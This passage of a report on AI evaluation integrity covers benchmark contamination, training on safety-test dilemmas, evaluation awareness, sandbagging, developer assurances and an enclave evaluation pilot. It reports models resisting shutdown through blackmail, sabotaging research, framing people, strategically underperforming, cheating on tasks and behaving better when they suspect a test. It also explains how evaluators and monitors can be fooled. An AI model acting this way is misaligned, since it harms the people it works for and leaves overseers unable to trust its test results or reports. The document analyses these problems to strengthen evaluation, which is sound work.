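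The margin means that honest developers get no credit for small improvements until these add up to a large one. The Ladder also does not protect against leaked questions. A model that has memorised the answers will beat its old score by far more than the margin, so the leaderboard will show the new score.

### Evidence that repeated testing does less harm

Real competitions have suffered less from repeated entries than is theoretically possible. Blum and Hardt examined a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, in which 200 teams predicted the quality of photographs. Kaggle scored the entries on 3,600 photographs during the contest and kept another 8,400 for the final ranking. After 1,785 valid entries, the leading teams' scores on the two sets differed by no more than chance would explain. The rankings hardly changed when Blum and Hardt recalculated them with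 their Ladder scoring method.

Blum and Hardt suggest that participants who care only about clear improvements already behave as if they were using a Ladder. Kaggle's rules probably help too, because the prize depends on the second set of photographs and a team gains nothing by tuning its entry to the first. AI developers have less reason for restraint, since they often advertise the same score they optimise. Evaluators could copy Kaggle by giving developers feedback on one set of questions and publishing a single result from another.

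Zhang and colleagues took their method from Recht and colleagues' 2019 study of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. Recht and colleagues collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers stayed in nearly the same order. If overfitting had caused the drop, the classifiers most heavily tuned to the old photographs should have lost their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop probably occurred because the new photographs were slightly harder.

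This is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which model is better, but less so for a regulator whose rule depends on the score itself. Suppose a medical image classifier must reach 90% before hospitals can use it. If it scores 92% on a familiar test but 80% on new images, it could be approved and then fall short of the required accuracy on patients' images, even if it ranks above other classifiers.

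### Semi-private questions and FrontierMath

The ARC Prize Foundation divides the abstract puzzles in its ARC-AGI benchmark by how much secrecy they need. Some are public, so that developers can see what the test involves. The foundation sends semi-private puzzles to hosted models under the zero-retention terms described earlier, and it keeps a third set off developers' servers altogether. According to Bucknall and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model took only the semi-private test because of the risk of exposure through the API.

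This protects the fully private puzzles, but it means they are never used on the best-known models. Comparing a model's scores on the semi-private and fully private sets would be the natural way to check whether its developer had trained on the semi-private puzzles. But the foundation can't do this with a closed model without exposing the private set too. It could instead write new puzzles for each check and retire them afterwards, or run the model in an enclave if the developer agreed.

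A developer may also gain access to unpublished questions by funding the benchmark. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, which kept most of them unpublished to prevent contamination. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and admitted that it should have been more open about the arrangement.

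No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke its agreement not to train on the problems, but having access to them still gave it other advantages. A developer with the problems and solutions can privately test as many versions of its model as it likes, choose the best one, and see which areas of mathematics need work. OpenAI's competitors could do none of this, so comparing their models with o3 was unfair even if everybody kept their promises. Conflicts of interest can also arise when an evaluator sells services to developers. Scale AI ranks developers' models and sells them training data, and its staff may prefer answers in the style they have taught a customer's model.

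Epoch AI's remedy was a held-out set of problems that OpenAI could not see. If a model does much better on the problems its developer has than on equally hard held-out ones, the developer's access has probably affected the score. This check needs a large held-out set. With only 50 held-out problems, a model with a true solve rate of 25% could easily score anywhere from 13% to 37% by chance, so a modest advantage from access would be undetectable.

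## Training for, patching for and underperforming in safety tests

Many safety tests measure what a model chooses to do rather than what it knows, and developers can train for these too. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training Claude on situations like those in a safety test brought the model close to a perfect score but did not improve its behaviour in separate audits (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*).

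### Rehearsing the dilemma

The test puts the model in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, it works as an assistant at a company and finds that it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. In others, it can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame somebody for a crime. Researchers call these scenarios honeypots because each offers the model a tempting chance to misbehave. Before extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

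Anthropic first had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas with the same structure as the test's, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. This had surprisingly little effect. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values worked much better. Anthropic then tried conversations less like the test, in which a user faces a dilemma and asks the model for advice.

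| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, showing good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

On this test alone, the models in the last two rows look equally safe. Anthropic could tell them apart because it also runs an automated audit, in which one AI model puts the tested model through many situations and another grades its behaviour. Training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained to give advice did best in it, though it was trained on a small fraction as much text.

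Without the audit, a developer would have seen misbehaviour fall from 22% to 1% and could reasonably have thought the problem was solved. A search for leaked questions, like those that researchers run on maths benchmarks, wouldn't have alerted the developer either, because the training dilemmas were similar to those in the test but not copies of them.

Kutasov and colleagues were trying to fix the behaviour, not to cheat, and they published the failure along with the success. They think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one trick prompt. But they took the blackmail test to represent a much broader fault, so training on it was likely to "narrowly fix the symptom". A dishonest developer could run the same training and advertise only the 1% result.

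The model trained on advice may have done better in the audit partly because its training answers were better, and not only because advice differs from the test. Claude rewrote every answer in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the model trained on advice still misbehaved in 19% of runs. Another experiment supports the broader idea that training data needn't resemble a test to improve behavior in it. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

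Anthropic's standard process is now to try different remedies until one also works on a held-out test. This is good practice, but reusing the held-out test gradually makes it less reliable, just as a leaderboard becomes less accurate when developers keep entering new versions and choosing the best. An outside evaluator could run an audit that the developer has never seen and report the result once, after the developer has settled on a model.

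### Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspects a test

The only models Anthropic has released after training them on such dilemmas are Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the smaller Haiku 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the document Anthropic published with the model to describe its abilities and risks, reports that the model behaved deceptively twice on about 52,000 prompts from the company's dilemma tests.

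This evidence is weaker than it sounds because most of the prompts were similar. Willison quotes the Haiku 4.5 system card, in which Anthropic describes the suite as many similar variants of three core scenarios. A model that has learned to handle those three scenarios can pass any number of variants. Kutasov and colleagues later reported that, in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models.

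Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes remarked that it might be in a test. In one of Anthropic's audits, a simulated user kept stating a strong political opinion and reversing it as soon as the model offered a more balanced view. After the third reversal, the model objected that people don't change their minds like this and that the user was probably testing it. Such remarks or refusals appeared in about 13% of the audit transcripts.

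Outside evaluators also found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested more often than earlier models did. UK AISI counted unprompted remarks about testing in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to testing 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. But Sonnet 4.5 did no better than its predecessors when UK AISI asked it to distinguish tests from real use, so it may have been more likely to mention tests without being much better at recognising them.

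Suspecting a test can change what the model does. Apollo found that the model never deceived on tasks where other models did so up to 12% of the time, but couldn't rule out that this was partly because it knew it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic saying that the model would "generally behave unusually well" after recognising a test. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, misbehaviour rose moderately. Transformer reports that the model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so part of the improvement was real.

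Anthropic said in the system card that it didn't fully understand where the habit came from. It expected the habit to be connected to its safety training, which had expanded to cover behaviours broadly similar to some of those it tested. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that he expects the same problem by default at any company that trains modern models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. Honeypot training could plausibly have added to the habit in Sonnet 4.5, since a model that sees thousands of invented companies where blackmail material is easy to find can learn to recognise a honeypot as well as how to behave in one.

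Anthropic responded by changing the training of its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to that model's system card, Anthropic removed all training prompts that resembled honeypots. It did not add training to discourage the model from talking about tests, because such training would have risked teaching it to keep quiet about them. A version saved early in training mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose as training continued and ended at about Sonnet 4.5's level. Anthropic suspects the rise came from a different part of the training, which taught the model to consider why a user might be asking for something.

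The Opus 4.5 result counts against honeypot training being the whole cause, but removing that training may still have helped. Suppressing test awareness in Opus 4.5 made its behaviour only slightly worse, and only in a few settings. This is modest evidence that the removal helped, because the two experiments used somewhat different methods and suppressing random features had a similar though weaker effect.

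Anthropic also lost confidence in its dilemma tests, which it had helped to spoil by training on similar material. It chose not to publish full results for Haiku 4.5, and by Opus 4.5 it relied mainly on other evidence about this kind of misbehaviour.

### How newer models respond to tests

According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs of evaluation awareness, up from between 32% and 36% for three recent models. These figures aren't comparable with the 13% for Sonnet 4.5, because they come from tools that read the model's internal activity and include only cases where the awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how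 much.

Reading only what a model writes can miss its awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 has significant rates of evaluation awareness and doesn't always put it into words. Apollo, quoted by Forkast, similarly said of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that if a model mentions tests less, it may be less aware of them, or its awareness may just be harder to see.

Models from other developers also show evaluation awareness. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost none to nearly the American level within months. Awareness also occurs outside tests of behaviour. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model worked out which public benchmark it was taking.

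A model's belief about a test's purpose may affect its behavior more than its suspicion that it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them a purpose for the test did. The correct purpose and a false one shifted their success rates substantially in opposite directions.

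*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment in which adding one line to a task that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1. This seems to contradict the finding above, but the two results may be compatible, because the line said that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which reveals the test's purpose as well as the fact that it is a test. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

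### What blinding keeps out of training

Hiding a test from the developer does not make its prompt less suspicious to the model. If the plot is cartoonish, only better writing will fix that. Anthropic uses a filter to reject some of its auditor's least plausible scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5's awareness scores were about 25% higher without the filter.

Blinding could also help indirectly, by affecting how the next model is trained. Anthropic could produce thousands of imitations of its dilemma tests because it had written the tests itself. A developer that had never seen an outside evaluator's scenarios could not imitate them so closely, so its next model would have less chance to learn their typical features. This is an inference from the Sonnet 4.5 case, and no experiment here tests it directly. The benefit may also be limited, because Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested returned after Anthropic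 removed the honeypots.

Models can also learn about tests from published descriptions of them. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes that developers filter details of specific evaluations and monitoring methods out of the training data for potentially dangerous models. The proposal rests mostly on conceptual arguments so far, and Cam's organisation, Geodesic, is running experiments on it. Unlike blinding, filtering depends on the developer's cooperation, and the developer's staff would still know the filtered details.

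Secrecy would also make it harder for an evaluator to show that its test scenarios predict how a model behaves in real use. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with real use only because OpenAI has records of real use. An evaluator that tells the developer nothing about a test can't ask for a matching sample of ordinary requests.

### Repairing more than the reported examples

Anthropic's blackmail case resembles selective patching, though not the crudest kind. Researchers had published a specific failure, Anthropic trained on scenarios like it, and Sonnet 4.5 then passed the test but still misbehaved in situations very different from it. With a patch in the strict sense, the model would have misbehaved even in situations much more like the test.

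After training on Anthropic's least effective set of corrected examples, about two thirds of the original misbehaviour remained. A developer that checked only the examples it had trained on might easily have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

A failure that has been fixed can return when the test changes slightly. On the research-sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After a fix, evaluators should therefore rerun the test with different names, settings and wording before trusting the result.

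An evaluator could also hold some failures back from the developer. Suppose it finds 60 prompts that get a model to give dangerous medical advice, reports 30 at random and keeps the rest. If the developer repairs the common cause, all 60 prompts should stop working. If none of the reported prompts works but 24 of the others still do, the developer has patched only the reported examples.

The developer could search its logs for the 30 withheld examples, since the evaluator probably found all 60 by sending them to the developer's servers. The evaluator can avoid this by writing new variants after the repair. Withholding examples also slows an honest repair, which is hard to justify for long if real users are getting the dangerous advice.

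### Why a developer might want a low score

A developer has a reason to sandbag when a high score would take its model over a capability threshold, the point at which it has promised to add costly safeguards. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to be below its CB-2 threshold for chemical and biological weapons and released it with the same biological safeguards. Thresholds are meant to spare developers the expense of further safeguards when a low result is accurate, but a falsely low result would save them just as much.

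The evidence from Apollo and Anthropic is of models underperforming on their own rather than companies weakening them. Apollo found that Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed when clues in the prompt suggested that a high score would lead someone to remove the ability being tested. Anthropic had not told it to do this. A company that deliberately weakened a model would have strong reasons not to disclose it, so public cases are a poor guide to how often companies do this.

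Models can also score low without anyone intending it. Anthropic measures dangerous abilities on "helpful-only" versions of its models, which it trains without the usual safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. On one test of whether a model can evade the safety screening of DNA orders, the two latest helpful-only versions of Opus 4.5 refused often, although earlier ones had refused less than 10% of the time. Anthropic didn't think this affected its overall conclusion. An outside evaluator who received only one of those later versions might have recorded its refusals as inability.

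Hiding the questions does nothing to stop a developer from underperforming on purpose, because it can weaken a model without knowing any of them. It could hand over an older snapshot, a version that refuses more, or one trained to do badly at biology in general. A secure enclave could prove which weights ran, but not that the developer had no stronger ones elsewhere. Checking the public product later would expose some swaps, but not those involving helpful-only versions, which are never released to the public.

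Anthropic looked for signs that Opus 4.5 itself was deliberately underperforming. Another Claude model graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests and flagged suspicious ones. Researchers concluded that every flag they reviewed was a grading error. Anthropic also looked for tests where scores fell substantially between earlier and later snapshots of the model. It traced the drops to refusals and to two tests that rewarded cheating.

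An outside evaluator could compare snapshots in the same way, and a sudden fall in performance would justify asking questions. But the developer chooses which snapshots to hand over, and could weaken all of them equally. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks would probably miss subtle underperformance that the model's output never mentioned. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the testing team also couldn't reliably tell the underperforming models from the decoys.

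### Written assurances to METR

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, asks developers questions that testing alone can't settle. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI filled in METR's "assurance checklist". METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the measured abilities and monitoring results weren't misleading. An AI review of GPT-5's reasoning also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically.

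METR redacted the checklist's exact wording from its public report, as Sato explained in an online comment on METR's behalf. Unfortunately, the value of an assurance depends on its wording. A company that hands over an old snapshot could truthfully say that it never trained the model to underperform. It would be harder for that company to sign a statement that the evaluator has the most capable version the company intends to release, with the same tools and computing time that customers will get. The company should also have to say whether it trained on material written to resemble the evaluator's tests, since the Sonnet 4.5 case shows that such training can make results misleading even without bad intent.

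Developers' answers have since become a larger part of METR's evidence. In September 2026, METR based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on background trends and information from Anthropic (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and control factors, and let METR interview a staff member. METR ran only a few tests itself, during ten business days of access. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR again relied partly on a questionnaire and a researcher interview (METR, 2026).

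Such answers are useful partly because the tests themselves have become harder to interpret. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, relying partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, which had also updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire.

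OpenAI had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It adds that an ordinary test before release can't establish whether a model is merely getting better at evading its developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems. Many assurances about training can't be verified without such access either, but an embedded evaluator could check them against the company's records.

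Even an unchecked assurance makes cheating riskier. A company that silently supplies a weakened model may be able to say later that nobody asked. If it has signed a specific statement, every engineer who worked on the weakened version knows the statement is false, and any of them could report it.

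## The Google DeepMind pilot that hid the prompts from the developer

In the summer of 2026, two outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model from Google DeepMind, in a setup meant to stop Google from reading their prompts or the model's answers. They ran the model in a secure enclave, which encrypts the data it processes so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights either.

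Without an enclave, an evaluator has to send its questions through the developer's API or obtain the model's weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading closed model's weights to protect a benchmark.

### The parties and their prompts

Five organisations took part:

- Google DeepMind supplied the model, and Google Cloud supplied the machine.
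- OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, supplied PySyft, the program through which the parties submitted and approved code.
- AVERI, a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, carried out the first evaluation.
- MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, provided AVERI's prompts.
- Singapore's AI Safety Institute carried out the second evaluation with its own private prompts, which tried to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

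AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether a chatbot gives harmful answers. No model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Suppliers wrote the prompts under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons didn't share them widely, even with the working groups that had defined the hazards. These precautions mattered as much as the hardware, because an enclave can't keep prompts secret if they have already leaked.

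AILuminate normally uses specialised AI models to decide which answers break its guidelines, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. In the pilot, AVERI's staff judged the answers themselves. That probably limited the number of prompts, and it means the result wouldn't be directly comparable with the grades AILuminate gives other models.

Nobody published a safety score from either evaluation. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The pilot is evidence that the method can run on a real product, but the public can't learn from it whether Gemini is safe. It also doesn't show whether hiding the prompts changed the result. The parties could have tested this by comparing the model's scores on AILuminate's older prompts and on equally difficult reserve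 prompts, and they could have published the difference without revealing any of the prompts.

All the first-hand accounts come from participants. Half of the technical report's 30 authors work at Google, and Trask works for both Google and OpenMined. Brundage said AVERI took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free API use from several, including Google DeepMind. The technical report nevertheless discusses its weaknesses openly and is the source of most of what is known about them.

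### Encrypting the memory

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the machine can inspect the memory of any program running on it. An enclave prevents this with encryption built into the chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it writes to disk, with keys that exist only in the protected memory.

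Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes two more protections. Even the kernel, the core of the operating system that normally controls everything on a machine, can't read the enclave's memory. The chip also disables debugging tools, which programmers could otherwise use to pause a program and look inside it.

A language model needs a graphics processor (GPU) as well as a main processor, and data could leak between the two. The pilot used an Intel processor with TDX encryption and a single NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that in systems of this kind, the main processor encrypts data before sending it to the GPU, which decrypts it only inside a protected region of its own memory. Hardware firewalls keep the rest of the machine out of that region.

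Encrypted memory cannot protect the prompts if the software inside the enclave is untrustworthy. That software has to read the prompts to process them, and it could secretly copy them to Google. AVERI therefore also needed to know exactly which software was running.

### Checking the software from outside

The enclave identifies its software with hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing a single character of a file produces a completely different hash. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A change in any layer therefore alters the list of hashes.

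The chip then signs the list with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into it. The signed list is called an attestation. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

An evaluator checks four things before it sends a prompt:

1. The signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate.
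2. The attestation includes a random number that the evaluator has just supplied, which shows that it isn't an old one replayed.
3. Every hash matches the value the evaluator expects.
4. The attestation contains the public key for the encrypted connection, so only the enclave that produced it can open what the evaluator sends.

Without the fourth check, a dishonest operator could show the evaluator a genuine attestation from one machine and receive the prompts on another.

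A matching hash proves that the enclave is running a particular program, but an evaluator still needs to know what that program does. Reproducible builds are meant to solve this. The developers publish the source code and set up the build so that it always produces the same file. Anyone can then read the code, build it and compare hashes. Evaluators can leave this check to someone they trust, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

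The lowest layers of firmware are closed, so evaluators have to trust Intel for them. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator can't prepare a special version for one victim. Evaluators can also refuse any version older than one they choose.

### Approving code with parts blacked out

Trask and colleagues explain the next step with a classic puzzle. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program, check that an enclave is running it, and send in their balances. The program outputs who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down. Both can trust it because they have read every line.

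A model evaluation is harder because the programs themselves contain secrets. Google doesn't want outsiders to read its inference code, and an evaluator may not want Google to read its scoring code. But each side needs some assurance that the other side's code won't leak its own secrets from the enclave.

The proposed solution is to let each side black out parts of its code. Any program for running a language model consists largely of elementary operations, such as adding two grids of numbers. These operations are in public software libraries, and only the way a company combines them is a trade secret. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network, so the evaluator can approve code that it can't fully read.

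Each party can also give the other a mock version of its model or test, so that they can write compatible code without seeing the original. Once both have uploaded their material, they review the redacted code, and PySyft runs nothing until both have approved it. They also agree in advance whether one or both of them will receive the result. Whichever party rents the machine can turn it off, but is supposed to have no other special control over it.

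The method protects the secrecy of the prompts much better than the accuracy of the score, because the list of permitted operations controls where data can go but not what the model does with it. A developer could hide a step that made its model refuse far more requests than usual, and that step might need only addition and multiplication. The model would then look safer than the public one without sending any text out of the enclave.

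### The path of one prompt

The table traces a hypothetical AVERI prompt through the pilot, assuming that the hardware and software work as intended. The prompt asks for help breaking into a neighbour's security camera.

| Where the prompt is | Its form | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| On AVERI's computer | Plain text until AVERI encrypts it | AVERI, MLCommons and the supplier that wrote it |
| On the way to the enclave | Encrypted | Nobody, though Google can see when data arrives and how much |
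| In the enclave's main memory | Encrypted by the chip | Software in the enclave, but no person |
| Between the main processor and the GPU | Encrypted | Nobody |
| In the GPU's protected region | Plain text | Google's model and inference code, but no person |
| On the way back, with the answer | Encrypted | Nobody until AVERI decrypts it |
| After the enclave shuts down | Plain text on AVERI's computer only | AVERI and whoever had the prompt before the test |

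Google's code still reads the prompt in plain text, as it would if AVERI had used the API, but it should be unable to save the prompt in Google's logs or show it to an employee.

In the technical report's general design, the evaluator receives only overall figures. In the pilot, AVERI also received the model's answers, because its staff had to read them to grade them. This seems a small concession by Google, since every API customer gets them.

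Google, by contrast, saw neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. This makes it hard for Google to fix only the behavior that was tested. If AVERI reported only that the model had sometimes helped with cyberattacks, Google couldn't train it to refuse only the camera question. But fixing the broader problem would also be harder without examples, so an evaluator that found a serious danger would probably have to reveal some of its prompts.

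### How far AVERI had to trust Google

The pilot fell short of the design in three ways. First, Google's inference code included proprietary operations that weren't in any public library. The team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering, so "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted it.

Second, outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody without them can produce an identical file.

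Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increased the trust placed in Google.

These weaknesses are more serious together than separately. In theory, an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. That is reassuring when the cloud provider has no stake in the test, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer. It owned the model, ran the data centre, built the operating system and vouched for the attestation. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It would be more accurate to say that Google couldn't see them without subverting its own system.

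That is still a big improvement on the API, where the developer automatically receives every prompt. It is most convincing as protection against accidents, because a prompt that never enters the ordinary logs can't end up in later training data by mistake. Trask and colleagues worry about such accidents as well as deliberate cheating, and doubt that contracts and promises not to keep logs can always prevent them.

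Researchers have also broken enclaves that were supposed to be secure. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, OpenMined's report on an earlier trial, and *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes to run safety benchmarks in enclaves, between them mention several kinds of attack:

- Side-channel attacks infer secrets from outward signs, such as how long a calculation takes.
- Fault injection disturbs a chip, for example by changing its voltage, until it makes a useful mistake.
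- Data sampling picks up scraps of information left in the processor's internal buffers.
- Memory aliasing makes two addresses refer to the same place in memory, which can let an attacker tamper with protected data.

Some of these attacks require physical access to the machine or control of the software that manages it. An outside hacker would rarely have either, but a cloud provider has both. Once a flaw is known, an attestation helps by showing which version is running, so evaluators can reject vulnerable ones. It doesn't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about, and evaluators can't make stolen prompts secret again.

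A simple improvement would be to run the enclave in another company's data centre. Google would then have to send its encrypted weights to a competitor such as Microsoft or Amazon, and trust the same hardware that it was asking AVERI to trust. A developer's willingness to do this would be good evidence of how secure it thinks enclaves are.

### From five rows of data to a commercial model

The earlier trial did use a neutral host. In 2024, OpenMined worked with Anthropic and UK AISI to run an evaluation in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100. Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation, so verification didn't depend on the developer or the evaluator.

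But neither side had anything confidential at stake. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had released to the public in 2019, and UK AISI used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions. The outside researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. The 2026 pilot improved on this by using a commercial model and secret prompts, and by letting the parties black out code, but it required more trust in the developer.

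In the 2024 trial, with everyone on the same call, the parties took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the evaluation and run it. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this. People spent the other 96% of the time writing, checking and approving.

The 28 minutes didn't include getting permission inside each organisation or setting up the system, and both take longer when the secrets are real. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review rather than computing. They put the extra computing overhead at under 5%, a figure from NVIDIA's measurements of the H100, not from the pilot.

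A thorough outside review can take a lot of work. NCC Group (2025) had ten consultants spend a total of 100 person-days examining Private AI Compute, another Google service that uses protected hardware, and the review still left out the AMD-based enclave platform. An AVERI test wouldn't need as much effort, because a single evaluation is much smaller than that service, but a nonprofit couldn't afford a review anywhere near that size for every new model. It would make more sense for one trusted group to review the common software thoroughly. Each evaluator would then only have to check what had changed.

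Trask and colleagues hope that checking an enclave will eventually be as easy as looking for the lock icon in a web browser. There may soon be more reason to invest in this, because from January 2028 Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits. MINT Research reports that Carly Tryens of AVERI thinks rules like this require security and privacy but include little detail on how to achieve them.

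Larger models would also need more GPUs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one, but the largest models have up to a few trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, one trillion weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 such GPUs. All of them would have to be in enclaves, with encrypted connections between them. According to the 2024 report, even the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model.

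Google also took a fairly small risk by choosing Flash-Lite, which it had described as the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family. In March 2026 it had already published test results for a successor, in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026). A leak of the older weights would have been embarrassing but would probably not have done much harm. The pilot therefore doesn't show that a developer would put its best model in an enclave.

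Developers that trust a third party can use simpler designs. NIST, the US standards agency, is setting up a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data in the agency's sealed-off environment. The first tasks involve analysing images. This keeps the questions away from developers without the elaborate exchange of code, but developers must let a government agency run their models. In medicine, MLCommons' MedPerf platform lets researchers test models on patient data that never leaves the hospital. MedPerf's developers have since run encrypted medical imaging models in the same Google enclave system the pilot used.

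The case for an enclave is strongest when neither side can safely hand its material to the other. For example, a government might want to know whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon but be unable to show the company its questions. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that such techniques could let evaluators keep sensitive or even classified material from developers. The enclave's remaining flaws would matter much more here than they did for AILuminate, because leaking a classified question could do more damage than spoiling a benchmark.

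### What Google still knew

Google knew that AVERI and Singapore's institute would test Gemini, because it had agreed to the tests and supplied the model. It also knew roughly when they would happen and what they would cover. MLCommons publishes AILuminate's hazard categories and its descriptions of the kinds of user who might ask for harmful things.

A developer with this information could still prepare by writing thousands of prompts in the published categories and training its model to refuse them. Some of this would be useful safety work, but it might improve the score much more than the model's behaviour, as happened with Anthropic's blackmail tests. The reserve prompts prevent a developer from memorising the questions, but evaluators would need new prompts in unfamiliar styles to catch a developer that had only practised the format.

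A developer could also cheat without such preparation by putting an unusually cautious version of its model in the enclave. Nothing suggests that Google did this, and it had little reason to because no published score was at stake. A developer facing a legally required audit might be more tempted.

The term "double-blind" is therefore misleading to anyone who knows it from drug trials, where blinding stops doctors from treating the two groups of patients differently. Google knew which copy of Gemini the evaluators would test and could have treated it differently from the others. Trask and colleagues also call their aim "mutual secrecy", which is a better name because the enclave hides both the prompts and the weights.

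An enclave test of this kind can't be covert, because the developer has to load the model. Covert tests would be possible if developers ran their ordinary services in enclaves and couldn't read any customer's prompts. An evaluator could then pose as a customer, and the developer couldn't see the questions or tell the account apart from others. But the developer also couldn't see what hackers and other dangerous users were doing, which is a serious drawback.

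### Whether the public gets the tested model

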